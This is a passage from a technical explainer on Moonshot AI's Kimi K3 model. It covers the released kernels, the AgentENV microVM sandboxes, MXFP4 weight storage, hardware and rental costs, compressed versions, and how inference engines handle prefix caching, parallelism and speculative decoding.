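Moonshot also did not release its kernel for generating text or a planner that divides long inputs among a GPU's processing units. The planner probably matters most for single long prompts. For a million-token prompt, the first kernel has more than six million independent jobs, but the second has only 96, one per head. An H100 has 132 processing units, so some would be idle without the planner.

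Other developers have produced faster kernels for newer chips. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) had AI agents optimize GPU code. On Nvidia's B200, the kernels that the agents adapted from another open library, FlashInfer, ran 1.96 times as fast as FlashKDA. Another project, KDA², reports 2.96 times FlashKDA's speed on the B300. Moonshot wrote FlashKDA's arithmetic with instructions that several generations of GPU support, so the code is portable but doesn't use the newest chips' special features.

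### Why AgentENV uses virtual machines

During reinforcement learning (RL), each attempt at a coding task needs an isolated environment, or sandbox. Many developers use containers, which start quickly but share the machine's kernel (the core of its operating system, unrelated to GPU kernels). According to codepointer, Moonshot's container sandboxes suffered kernel panics and deadlocks when running K3's more aggressive agents. A kernel crash stops every container on the machine, including those of agents that did nothing unusual.

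AgentENV, which Moonshot built with its partner KVCache.ai, runs each sandbox as a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent can mount disks, run containers or start another virtual machine inside the sandbox without affecting the host's kernel. AgentENV builds on Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services created for its Lambda service. Firecracker starts a minimal machine in about 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. *Tide* (2026) finds that commercial agent platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore also favor microVMs, because one server may run agents for many customers.

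Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes during K3's training and evaluation. They came from 1,505,678 images, which are templates with different operating systems and software, an average of about 34 sandboxes per image. No server could hold all the images, so AgentENV loads the parts a sandbox needs and clears unused parts from the local disk.

### Pausing, restoring and forking

A sandbox can spend as much as 98% of its time waiting for the model's next action. At that rate, only about 20 of 1,000 sandboxes are active at any moment. If each uses 4 gigabytes of memory, together they take up 4 terabytes. If AgentENV could pause the idle ones with no overhead, 80 gigabytes would be enough.

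Moonshot reports that saving a sandbox's state takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49 milliseconds. Saving can happen while the model is writing its next step, so only the resume time should delay the agent, adding 49 seconds over 1,000 commands. Pausing makes sense because K3 often reasons for much longer than a fraction of a second.

AgentENV saves the disk and the memory in different ways:

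- **Disk.** The sandbox writes only to the top layer of a stack of disk layers. To save the disk, AgentENV seals that layer and puts an empty one on top. It copies no files, though sealing takes longer if the agent has written a lot.
- **Memory.** AgentENV gets a list from Firecracker of the memory pages that changed since the last save, and copies only those. This requires a modified version of Firecracker.

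When several sandboxes start from the same saved state, they share one copy of its memory. A sandbox gets its own copy of a page only when it changes that page.

Forking uses the same saved state to make up to 16 copies of a running sandbox on the same machine. A team can install a project's software once and then start several attempts from that point. Moonshot also forks finished sandboxes for grading, so the grader can run tests or delete files in the copy without changing the original.

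*TimeTravelContainer* (2026) criticizes this design on the grounds that AgentENV writes the full memory image to storage and reads it back to make a clone. The paper's own system forks sandboxes directly in memory. The criticism is right that AgentENV goes through storage, but the code that codepointer examined copies only the changed pages by default, so repeated forks of one sandbox should have less overhead than the paper suggests.

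The developers' performance figures also differ. In its report, Moonshot claims memory overcommitment of up to 6.5 times, meaning that sandboxes on a server with 1 terabyte of memory can be allocated 6.5 terabytes in total. The project's documentation, kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, gives 9.6 times in production and a pause time below 100 milliseconds. Different workloads or later improvements could explain the gap, but the developers give no breakdown.

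AgentENV needs a recent Linux kernel and access to the processor's virtualization features, which some rented cloud servers don't offer. It accepts the same commands as E2B, a commercial sandbox service, so E2B customers can switch by changing the server address. MarkTechPost's *Kimi AI and kvcache-ai Open Sources ‘AgentENV’* notes that the documentation calls the software for coordinating many servers a prototype. The repository contains no RL code, and Moonshot has not released the reward models. A team would also have to supply its own tasks and graders.

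### MiniTriton and nano-kpu

K3 itself wrote two of the published projects, both demonstrations under open-source licenses.

MiniTriton is a compiler that turns short programs into GPU kernels, much like the established tool Triton. Moonshot AI reports that it matched or beat Triton on the benchmarks it supports. It also completed a training run of nanoGPT, a small teaching model, with results close to the reference. Most developers have no reason to replace Triton with it, but writing a compiler is a better test of K3's programming than writing a single kernel, because its parts all have to work together.

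nano-kpu is a chip design for running a tiny model with K3's architecture. K3 designed and checked it in one 48-hour run with open-source tools. Digital Citizen's *Kimi K3 AI model reportedly designed a functional inference chip* gives an area of 3.981 square millimeters and a speed of 8,721 tokens per second. The speed comes from a simulation, and K3 used a 45-nanometer design library rather than a modern commercial manufacturing process.

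Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in the model's development, but the company does not specify which of the published kernels K3 worked on.

### What an outside team could reproduce

Tim Rots's independent reimplementation is the best evidence of how much the report discloses. Rots implemented the architecture from the report's description and got 2.778 trillion total parameters and 104.108 billion activated parameters, almost exactly Moonshot's figures. The code also passed all 200 tests of MoonEP's bound with randomly skewed loads, including one where every token went to the same place.

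Matching counts show that the layers have the right sizes, but a wrong formula inside a layer could leave the count unchanged. Rots therefore compared the faster methods with slow reference versions. One test split a long text among several processors. In ordinary linear attention, each processor can add its part to the total. KDA also fades and corrects what earlier parts have stored, so simple addition gave an error of more than 10%. The method in Moonshot's report matched the single-processor result to within rounding error.

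Rots has trained only a 19.8-million-parameter model, about 1/140,000 the size of K3. After the model trained for 3,000 steps on documentation and source code, a parser could read 70% of its output, compared with 82% of the training text. This shows that the parts work together in a small text model, but it cannot test the stability problems Moonshot encountered with 896 experts.

Rots's code cannot train a large model. It has no launcher for multiple servers, its version of MoonEP moves tokens only within one process, and its version of AgentENV tracks sandbox states without running any sandboxes. Rots had to choose values for nine settings that the report's main specification leaves out. The code is licensed under the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish its source. The *k3* repository, which works with the training program Megatron Lite, also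 lacks the components for distributed training.

What a team can do with the public material depends on the goal:

| Goal | Public starting point | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model with K3's architecture | Moonshot's report, Rots's code, flash-linear-attention | Data and a few GPUs |
| Train a large model with many experts | MoonEP | A distributed training program that stores weights in MoonEP's layout |
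| Train K3 further with RL | The weights, AgentENV | Tasks, graders, an RL program and a large cluster |
| Repeat K3's own RL | The method in Moonshot's report, AgentENV | All of the above, plus the unreleased base model |
| Train K3 again from the start | The method in Moonshot's report | The data, the missing software and a far larger budget |

The third goal is realistic for a well-funded company, and Applied Compute has already trained K3 further. Exact reproduction is not feasible for the last two, because a team with different data and graders would produce a different model even if it copied every published method.

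Most reported uses of the tools since July have been adaptations to other systems. PFCCLab's *MoonEP ❤️ PaddlePaddle* makes MoonEP work with PaddlePaddle, the framework of the Chinese company Baidu, and includes tests for two and four GPUs. Moore Threads' *FlashKDA Compatibility Wrapper (flash_kda)* keeps FlashKDA's interface but replaces the code underneath, so that programs written for FlashKDA can run on the Chinese chipmaker's own GPUs. Neither project reports using Moonshot's tools to train a large model.

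## The weight files and the hardware needed to hold them

Most organizations that download Kimi K3 want to run it rather than train it, and the first obstacle is memory. In BF16, a 16-bit format, the weights would take 5.6 terabytes (TB). Moonshot AI stores nearly all of them in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, which reduces the download to 1.56 TB. That is still more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 or B200 GPUs.

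### How MXFP4 stores a weight

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. In MXFP4, one bit gives the sign and the other three give a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Most weights in a model are far smaller than 1, so each block of 32 neighboring weights also has an 8-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies every number in the block. A block therefore needs 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight.

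The table encodes eight weights from a block whose largest weight is 0.17. Dividing 0.17 by 6, the top of the range, gives about 0.028, and the nearest power of two, 1/32, becomes the block's scale. The software divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest available value. To read a weight back, it multiplies the stored value by the scale. The code of *tiny-random/kimi-k3*, a miniature K3 for debugging, uses this procedure. Moonshot may choose its scales slightly differently.

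| Weight | Divided by 1/32 | Nearest value | Four bits | Weight read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.170 | 5.44 | 6 | 0111 | 0.1875 |
| 0.130 | 4.16 | 4 | 0110 | 0.1250 |
| −0.100 | −3.20 | −3 | 1101 | −0.0938 |
| 0.060 | 1.92 | 2 | 0100 | 0.0625 |
| −0.042 | −1.34 | −1.5 | 1011 | −0.0469 |
| 0.030 | 0.96 | 1 | 0010 | 0.0313 |
| 0.012 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0001 | 0.0156 |
| −0.006 | −0.19 | 0 | 1000 | 0 |

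After decoding, the largest weight is 10% too large and the smallest is zero. A single extreme weight would cause larger errors. If one of the other 24 weights in the block were 3.0, the scale would have to be 1/2, and six of the eight weights in the table would round to zero. Because each block has only 32 weights, an extreme weight can affect at most 31 others.

MXFP4 is an open standard supported by the newest Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and Moonshot says it chose the format for "broad hardware compatibility". K2.5 used INT4, a 4-bit format with evenly spaced values.

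The activations that enter the experts use MXFP8, which works like MXFP4 but gives each number 8 bits. Activations get more bits because they change with every token and tend to include more extreme values than weights do. They don't affect the size of the download. Nvidia's older H100 and H200 GPUs have no 4-bit arithmetic, so software for them expands the weights just before multiplying. Those GPUs get the memory savings of MXFP4 but not the faster arithmetic.

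### Training with rounded weights

Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training, in which the model works with rounded weights while it learns. According to the company's model card, this started with supervised fine-tuning and continued through the rest of training. A developer can instead round a finished model's weights to 4 bits, but then nothing compensates for the rounding errors.

In this kind of training, the software keeps a more precise copy of every weight. At each step it rounds the copies, runs the model with the rounded values and measures the error. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the rounding gives no useful gradient. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, computes the gradient for the rounded weight and applies it to the precise copy. After many small updates, the copy may round to a different value.

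Suppose an output is the sum of three weights, 1.2, 1.15 and 1.15, and the correct answer is 3.5. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.5 after training gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With quantization-aware training, the output of 3 is too low, so each update raises the precise copies of all three weights. The first soon passes 1.25 and rounds to 1.5. The output is now exactly 3.5, so the updates stop, even though 1.5 is further from the original 1.2 than 1 was.

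*QAT* (2025) describes Moonshot's earlier use of the method in Kimi K2 Thinking, whose INT4 weights let it generate text about twice as fast. K3's rounding began only after pre-training, so its weights did exist at higher precision before then, contrary to what one participant concluded in a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page. Training entirely in 4 bits is harder. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) needed random rounding and a mathematical transformation to get accurate gradients from MXFP4 arithmetic.

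Nobody outside Moonshot can measure how much quantization-aware training helped K3, because the company has not published a 16-bit version of the finished model. Rounding a model's weights after training often lowers its average score only slightly. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) reports that converting Kimi K2.5 to NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, lowered its average score on six tests from 82.4 to 81.9. That was a fairly easy case, since Moonshot had already released K2.5 in 4 bits. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, the average fell by 1.3 points, but the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 85.1 to 78.9. Quantization-aware training is most useful for protecting against uneven losses like this one.

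### Where the 1.56 terabytes come from

Moonshot AI rounds only the weights of the routed experts. Its configuration file excludes attention, the shared experts, the first layer's feed-forward network, the output layer and the image encoder from rounding. The table gives the size of each part, calculated from the dimensions in that file.

| Part | Parameters (billions) | Bits per weight | Size (GB) |
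|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,722.7 | 4.25 | 1,446.5 |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) layers | 30.6 | 16 | 61.2 |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) layers | 5.6 | 16 | 11.1 |
| Shared experts | 12.2 | 16 | 24.3 |
| Projections into and out of the routed experts | 4.7 | 16 | 9.5 |
| Input and output vocabulary tables | 2.3 | 16 | 4.7 |
| Routers, first feed-forward network, image encoder | 1.7 | 16 | 3.4 |
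| Total | 2,780 | | 1,560.7 |

The rows below the routed experts add up to 57 billion parameters. This is slightly more than the roughly 55 billion that run for every token, probably because the activated count leaves out the image encoder and the input table.

The cloud company Hyperstack measured the 96 weight files at 1,560.94 GB, within 0.02% of the total. This is good evidence that Moonshot left everything except the routed experts in 16 bits. If it had rounded the whole model, the files would come to 1,477 GB. Nvidia (2026) also describes the original as having MXFP4 experts and BF16 attention.

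The weight files total 1.56 TB, though many accounts give the size as 1.4 TB. The files are 1.42 TB in the binary terabytes some software uses, which are 2⁴⁰ bytes each. Multiplying 2.8 trillion weights by half a byte also gives about 1.4 TB, but that leaves out the scales and the 16-bit parts. The difference matters to anyone buying hardware, because the files do not fit in 1.5 TB of memory.

The 16-bit parts make up only 7% of the files but account for most of what a GPU reads to produce one token for one user. The 16 selected experts in each layer come to 26 GB across the model, while the parts that every token uses come to 111 GB. Shrinking the attention weights would therefore do more to speed up answers for a single user than shrinking the experts further.

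Nvidia's version of K3 stores the main attention weights in 8 bits and converts the experts to NVFP4 without retraining. Its scores on six tests changed by −0.8 to +0.5 points, with an average change of −0.1. The download is no smaller, at about 1.6 TB, because NVFP4 stores more scale factors, which bring it to about 4.5 bits per weight.

### Memory for each request

The server also needs memory for the text it is working on. Each of K3's 24 MLA layers stores 576 numbers per token, or 1,152 bytes in BF16, so all 24 use 27,648 bytes per token. A full context of 1,048,576 tokens takes 29 GB.

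Each request also needs a fixed amount of memory for the KDA layers' 6,624 matrices, one for each head in each layer. These matrices and a short record of recent tokens for the convolutions take up about 220 MiB (230 million bytes) in BF16, or twice as much in the 32-bit format FP32. LMSYS reports about 54 MB per GPU when eight GPUs share the model, which is consistent with FP32.

At that precision, the KDA state takes as much memory as about 16,000 tokens of MLA cache. A server therefore uses most of its request memory for KDA when handling many short chats and for MLA when handling long documents.

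When eight GPUs split each layer in the usual way, every GPU keeps a full copy of the cache, because the heads of an MLA layer share one cache and the software cannot divide it by head. A single million-token request then takes up 29 GB on each GPU, or 232 GB in total. With this arrangement, LMSYS had room for 1.5 million tokens on eight Nvidia GB300 GPUs, enough for one request of maximum length or about ten coding sessions of 142,000 tokens, the median that SemiAnalysis found. Dividing the cache by token position instead raised the capacity to 12.2 million tokens.

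Operators often set the context limit below the million tokens on K3's model card to leave room for several users. Nvidia tested its version on eight B300 GPUs with a limit of 196,608 tokens, and Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4 bit on a single 8xB300 pod* gives 128K for the same hardware. An organization that wants the full context should check this setting before renting a server.

### Which servers can hold the model

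The table compares the advertised memory of common systems with the 1,561 GB of weights. Any memory left after loading the weights has to hold the requests and the software's working space.

| System | Memory per GPU (GB) | Total (GB) | Left after the weights (GB) | Holds K3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H100 | 80 | 640 | −921 | No |
| 8 Nvidia H200 | 141 | 1,128 | −433 | No |
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 192 | 1,536 | −25 | No |
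| 16 Nvidia H200 | 141 | 2,256 | 695 | Yes |
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 288 | 2,304 | 743 | Yes |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 288 | 2,304 | 743 | Yes |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 80 | 2,560 | 999 | Yes |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | 192 | 3,072 | 1,511 | Yes |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of another open-source program that runs K3, recommends eight B300s or eight MI355Xs as the easiest setup. Both fit in a single server. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, tells customers that they need several servers, but it considered only GPUs with 192 GB. Eight B200s do miss by a very small margin, and anyone relying on the "1.4 TB" figure would expect them to work.

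The H200 takes more effort. vLLM's recipe for K3 lists two servers of eight GPUs each as a verified setup, but *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a run that used SGLang because a memory bug kept vLLM from loading the weights. Each GPU held 102.75 GB of weights, more than a sixteenth of the files' total size, probably because the software copies some parts to several GPUs.

Twenty H100s would have enough memory for the weights, but the software divides the model most easily among 8, 16 or 32 GPUs. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) lists 112, 56 and 28 complete routed experts per GPU in each layer for these three sizes. Hyperstack used 32 H100s in four servers and kept the full million-token context, although vLLM's developers don't list the H100 as supported.

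The server also needs disk space for the files. Downloading them at one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. Nvidia's eight-B300 server took about 18 minutes to start, using a program that loads the files quickly.

Training K3 further takes much more hardware than running it. LMSYS used 64 GB300s, even though it trained only small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged. The training program used a 16-bit copy of the model and needed about 155 GiB per GPU to start, while the program that generated the practice answers peaked near 225 GiB. Each GPU had 277 GiB, so the two programs had to run one at a time.

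### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

Moonshot AI recommends "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators", at least eight times as many GPUs as the smallest setup, and says this is for efficiency. The company has not published a minimum, as the cloud company Northflank points out, although some readers have taken 64 to be one.

One expert takes up 17.5 MB, and a GPU has to read all of it whether the expert processes one token or a hundred. Serving many requests at once spreads each read over more tokens. With 56 simultaneous requests, each expert gets an average of one token per step.

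How many requests can run at once depends on memory. A request with 50,000 tokens of context needs about 1.8 GB, including an FP32 KDA state. Eight B300s have 743 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 400 such requests if the software divides the cache without duplication. At that number, each expert gets about seven tokens per step.

With 64 B300s, each GPU could use 137 GB to hold its share of the experts and its own copy of everything else. That would leave 9.7 TB in total, enough for about 5,300 requests, and each expert would get about 95 tokens per step. The 64 GPUs could therefore serve 13 times as many requests as 8 GPUs. Both estimates ignore working space, which would reduce the totals somewhat.

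The traffic between experts on different GPUs also requires fast connections. A "supernode" links dozens of GPUs with connections as fast as those inside an ordinary server. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, links 72. Eight separate servers with eight GPUs each would have the same memory as a supernode of 64, but much of the traffic would go through a slower network.

A host with thousands of customers has good reason to follow Moonshot's advice, but a company with a few dozen users would leave most of a 64-GPU system idle. The documentation for Dynamo, Nvidia's program for coordinating inference servers, includes a recipe for an intermediate setup with 16 GB300s.

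### Renting, buying or paying per token

Runpod rents eight B300s for about $72 an hour, or $52,560 for a 730-hour month. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, or $46,720 a month. At Runpod's price per GPU, 64 B300s would cost about $420,000 a month.

Purchase prices are less certain, because the figures here are guesses from a Hugging Face discussion, not price quotes. One participant estimated $1 million to $1.5 million for a new cluster, and another considered that reasonable. They put the lowest realistic price for used GPUs at about $350,000, and the price of 22 new H100s without servers at $550,000 to $660,000. If the first estimate is right, buying a new cluster costs as much as renting from Runpod for 19 to 29 months, before electricity, space and staff.

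The cheapest proposal was a cluster of 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop computers from Nvidia, for about $100,000. Each has 128 GB of memory, and the total of 2,048 GB is enough to hold the full model. The participant who suggested this had seen clusters of that size work but had not yet run K3 on one. The Sparks' memory is much slower than a data center GPU's, so the cluster would suit an individual or a small group.

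Whether renting is worthwhile depends on how much the same work would cost through Moonshot's API, which usually charges $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens, and $0.30 per million tokens of repeated input still in the cache. The table shows how much work a company would need each month for the API bill to reach $52,560. The last column gives the output speed the rented server would have to average, day and night, to do that work.

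| Type of work | Input tokens per month | Output tokens per month | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal input and output, nothing cached | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion | 1,111 |
| 20 input tokens per output token, nothing cached | 14.0 billion | 0.70 billion | 267 |
| 20 input tokens per output token, 90% of input cached | 39.8 billion | 1.99 billion | 758 |
| 320 input tokens per output token, 90% of input cached | 85.2 billion | 0.27 billion | 101 |

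The last row has about the same ratio as the coding sessions in SemiAnalysis's traces, and Moonshot reports a cache hit rate above 90% for coding on its own API. For comparison, LMSYS got up to 541 output tokens per second from eight GB300s while replaying real coding sessions. By that standard, one server could plausibly do enough work to justify its rent in the second and fourth rows, but not in the first or third. This is only a rough guide, because a server's speed also depends on the mix of input and output.

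These figures assume that the server is busy all the time. A team that works 40 hours a week uses it for less than a quarter of the month, so the server would need to run more than four times as fast during working hours. The fourth row would then require over 420 tokens per second, close to the most that LMSYS measured. Renting by the hour and shutting the server down overnight would help, though Runpod estimates that setup takes 60 minutes.

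For most companies, the API or another host is cheaper than running their own server. Renting a server can save money for a company that runs long coding sessions around the clock. Others may want their own server to keep control of their data or to fine-tune the model.

One participant in the Hugging Face discussion quoted API prices of $0.03 and $0.13 per million tokens, about a hundredth of Moonshot's actual prices, which made the API look even cheaper.

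### Smaller versions

Several groups have compressed K3 further so that it runs on less hardware. A 4-bit version saves almost no memory, because the expert weights are already stored in 4 bits. Substantial savings require about 2 bits per weight or fewer, and these versions are made by rounding the finished model's weights without retraining it.

Unsloth's *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* gives the most detailed measurements. The third column of the table shows the average over the whole model, including the parts that keep higher precision. The fourth shows how often the smaller version and the original have the same most likely next token.

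| Version | Size (GB) | Bits per weight | Same top token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original precision | 1,560 | 4.5 | – | 1.46 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 861 | 2.5 | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 711 | 2.0 | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| UD-IQ1_M | 649 | 1.9 | 81.2% | 2.36 |
| UD-IQ1_S | 594 | 1.7 | 78.9% | 2.58 |

Unsloth calls the agreement figure "accuracy", but it doesn't measure whether answers are correct. Some disagreements are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. In a long coding session, though, the smallest version would choose a different token about one time in five, and one wrong file name can spoil the work that follows.

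The smallest version needs about 610 GB of memory, which can combine GPU memory and slower ordinary memory. Unsloth ran it on four B200s and compared it with other models in *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*. The comparison used a single prompt for an animation of a bursting aquarium, so it provides very little evidence of general ability.

qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* offers two versions of 580 and 540 GB, with perplexities of 1.92 and 1.96. The smaller one also removes 64 of the 896 experts in each layer. These figures look better than Unsloth's, but perplexity depends on the test text, so the two sets may not be comparable. The method of compression makes a large difference. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 54.6 for another group's 619 GB version, which is larger than its own smallest one and close to useless.

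QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* takes up 965 GB, so it fits on a single server of eight H200s with room for a context of about 729,000 tokens. In the 59 layers whose experts are stored at 2 bits per weight, the typical rounding error is 45% of the typical weight, compared with 4% for QuantTrio's 4-bit format. QuantTrio has not tested how this error affects K3's answers.

Tests on K2.5 give the best indication of how much such compression reduces performance. Lee and colleagues removed half of the model's expert weights, stored the rest in 4 bits and adjusted them to reproduce the original experts' outputs. The compressed model kept 96% of the original's average score, while three older methods kept between 82% and 91%. Its score on school mathematics problems still fell from 94.4 to 88.7, and the tests did not include long coding tasks, where small errors have more time to accumulate.

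## How inference software runs the model

An organization with enough memory for Kimi K3 also needs an inference engine, the program that loads the weights, schedules users' requests and generates the tokens. Engines could run Kimi K2.5 with little new code because they already supported models with a similar design. K3 was harder to support, mainly because most of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and don't keep an ordinary cache.

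Moonshot recommended three engines at release, vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. According to vLLM (2026), the vLLM developers had suggested that Moonshot announce the model before publishing the weights, so that the developers could test their code against the finished model. Moonshot also contributed the first version of vLLM's K3 code. Umans, a small hosting company, served K3 from release day without a partnership with Moonshot. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* attributes this to the open weights and the engines' same-day support.

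### Why existing engines needed new code

The model adds each new token's keys and values to an ordinary KV cache and never changes the earlier entries, so requests that begin with the same text can share one copy of the entries for that text. To go back to token 500, the engine ignores the entries after it.

A KDA layer overwrites its matrices at every token. After token 1,000, the engine can't recover the state from token 500 unless it saved a copy. Two requests can't share a working state, because the first one to continue would overwrite it. The engine must therefore give each request its own copy of a saved state. It also needs both kinds of memory from exactly the same point in the text.

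Two standard ways of saving time require the software to return to an earlier point in the text. Prefix caching does this to reuse work from an earlier request, and speculative decoding does it to discard wrong guesses.

### Prefix caching

A coding agent sends its whole history with every request. In an example from Moonshot's report, which codepointer recounts, a request has 400,000 tokens of history and 4,000 new ones. The engine processes only the new tokens if the history is cached, and all 404,000 if it isn't. At Moonshot's API prices, the input costs about 13 cents with the cache and $1.21 without it.

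To find reusable text, the engine divides each prompt into blocks of 512 tokens and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each block. A block's hash also depends on all the blocks before it, so a match means the whole text up to that point is the same. The full-attention layers can resume at the end of any matching block, but the KDA layers can resume only where the engine saved a copy of their state (a checkpoint). The engine therefore finds the longest matching text, goes back to the last checkpoint within it, and resumes processing there. If 5,120 tokens match and the last checkpoint is at token 2,560, the engine reprocesses the 2,560 tokens in between.

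Each checkpoint takes about 430 MB of memory for all the KDA layers together. Saving one at every block of the 400,000-token history would take about 340 GB, roughly 30 times as much as the history's KV cache. Saving one every 32,000 tokens would take about 5 GB.

Engines therefore save checkpoints at only a few selected positions. vLLM always saves one at the end of a prompt, because the next turn of a conversation usually begins with that prompt. It can also save checkpoints at regular intervals. Requests may also share only the first part of a prompt. For this case, both vLLM and SGLang use ideas from *Marconi* (2024), a paper on prefix caching for models that mix attention types.

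Suppose three customers send the same long manual to vLLM, each with a different question. For the first request, vLLM saves a KDA checkpoint only at the end of the whole prompt, which is past the end of the manual. For the second, it finds the manual in the KV cache but has no KDA checkpoint at the manual's end, so it processes the manual again and saves one there. It starts the third request from that checkpoint.

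vLLM's developers also had to change how the engine matches text to blocks of memory. A KDA state is much larger than one token's entry in the KV cache, so vLLM stores it in a large block that corresponds to thousands of tokens. In the example that codepointer reproduces from the report, one memory block covers 6,144 tokens, or 12 hash blocks. For comparison, one layer's KDA state in 32-bit format takes up as much memory as about 5,650 tokens in a full-attention layer. Before this work, vLLM could reuse text only up to the end of a full memory block, so with blocks of this size two requests with their first 6,000 tokens in common would have shared nothing. It can now save and find a state partway through a block. Other models that mix the two kinds of layer, such as Qwen3.5, have the same problem, as *FrontierReplay* (2026) explains, so the new code is useful beyond K3.

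A host with many servers must also choose where to send each request. Moonshot sends a session to the cluster that already holds its cache, since moving the request takes less work than moving gigabytes of data. It also limits how many very long requests it admits at once, so they don't hold up short ones.

### Dividing the work among GPUs

Reading the prompt (prefill) and writing the answer (decode) put different demands on GPUs, so large hosts often run them on separate groups of GPUs. LMSYS recommends dividing the model differently in each group.

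The usual method, tensor parallelism, gives each of eight GPUs an eighth of every layer. After each layer, all eight have to combine their results before any can continue. For prefill, SGLang uses pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a run of complete layers. The first GPU has layers 1 to 12, the second has 13 to 24, and so on. The engine cuts the prompt into chunks. When the first GPU finishes a chunk, it passes the results to the second GPU and starts on the next chunk. The GPUs send results while they compute, so they spend little time waiting. According to SGLang's guide, communication adds a delay of 0.88 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens, compared with 9.38 milliseconds for tensor parallelism.

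A pipeline needs enough chunks to keep every GPU busy. Eight GPUs process n chunks in n + 7 steps, so each GPU works 42% of the time with 5 chunks and 93% with 100. The chunks can come from different requests. On eight GB300 GPUs with 8,000-token prompts, the pipeline had 1.45 to 1.72 times the capacity of a combination of tensor and expert parallelism. It did worse only with a single request.

Decode produces one token at a time for each request, which is too little work to fill such a pipeline. Decode's main problem is that tensor parallelism keeps a full copy of the KV cache on every GPU. SGLang can instead divide the cache by token position, a method called decode context parallelism. With eight GPUs, the first stores tokens 0, 8, 16 and so on, the second stores tokens 1, 9, 17 and so on, and each GPU computes attention over the tokens it stores.

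The GPUs can combine these partial results exactly because attention produces a weighted average. Each GPU sends its average and total weight. If one GPU has an average of 10 with a weight of 3, and another has an average of 2 with a weight of 1, the overall average is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 8. Combining the results takes one exchange of data per full-attention layer. A KDA state has no separate entries for tokens, so the engine still divides the KDA layers by head, with 12 heads on each GPU.

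LMSYS raised the cache's capacity on eight GB300s from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens by dividing the cache among the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each. It then replayed real coding sessions with both arrangements, either of which could move unused cache to ordinary computer memory. With full copies, throughput collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions because their caches no longer fit on the GPUs. With the cache divided, throughput rose to 541 tokens per second at 48 sessions, or about 11 per session.

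After that, the KDA states limit how many requests can run at once. By default, SGLang sets aside separate memory for KDA states and KV cache at startup, so one can fill up while the other still has space. An optional setting lets them share the same memory, filling it from opposite ends.

vLLM had only a prototype of decode context parallelism when K3 came out. vLLM included the method in its release-day support for K3.1 Pro in November.

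### Speculative decoding

Normally a model runs all its layers once for every token it generates. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead. The large model checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. When a server has only one user, a pass that checks eight positions takes little longer than one that produces a single token. The checking rule preserves the large model's probabilities, so the method makes K3 faster without making its answers worse.

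K3's published configuration has no built-in layers for speculation, which means predicting tokens ahead. Moonshot trained a separate EAGLE-3 draft model for this, according to Diogenes. *Exstill* (2026) describes EAGLE-3 as a single layer that takes the large model's internal vectors as input and predicts one token after another. SGLang's developers trained their own draft model using DSpark, which predicts a whole block of tokens at once. Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, trained and published another DSpark model. The speeds that SGLang and vLLM report with speculation therefore come from the DSpark models, not from Moonshot's draft model.

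The gain from speculation depends on how predictable the text is. With Inferact's model, K3 produced about 4.73 tokens per pass for coding and 2.61 for creative writing. vLLM reports that speculation raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GB300s, but the speculative run in its published test instructions uses predictable text. If a pass takes the same time for both kinds of text, creative writing would run at about 200 tokens per second.

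On a busy server, checking guesses takes computing power away from other requests. In SGLang's chat test, K3 advanced by about 2.7 tokens per pass, so most of the eight positions it checked were wasted. SGLang's draft model also estimates how likely each guess is to be right, and the engine can drop guesses that aren't worth checking. With 256 simultaneous requests, this raised throughput by 68% for chat and 24% for mathematics. With fewer than eight requests, it made no difference or slowed the server slightly.

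With a later draft model from the developer LightSeek, K3 ran 2.15 times as fast for one user but only 1.51 times as fast for sixteen at once. The draft model's card, *kimi k3 eagle3.1 mla*, reports that the number of drafted tokens K3 accepted did not change as the load rose. The smaller gain therefore came from the work of checking the guesses, not from worse guesses.

### Replaying inputs instead of saving states

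Rejected guesses are a problem for KDA. If K3 checks eight tokens and keeps three, the engine needs the state from after the third token, but the layers have already processed all eight. The simplest solution is to save every state matrix after every token. K3 has 6,624 of these matrices at 64 KB each, so saving eight copies of them takes about 3.5 GB per request.

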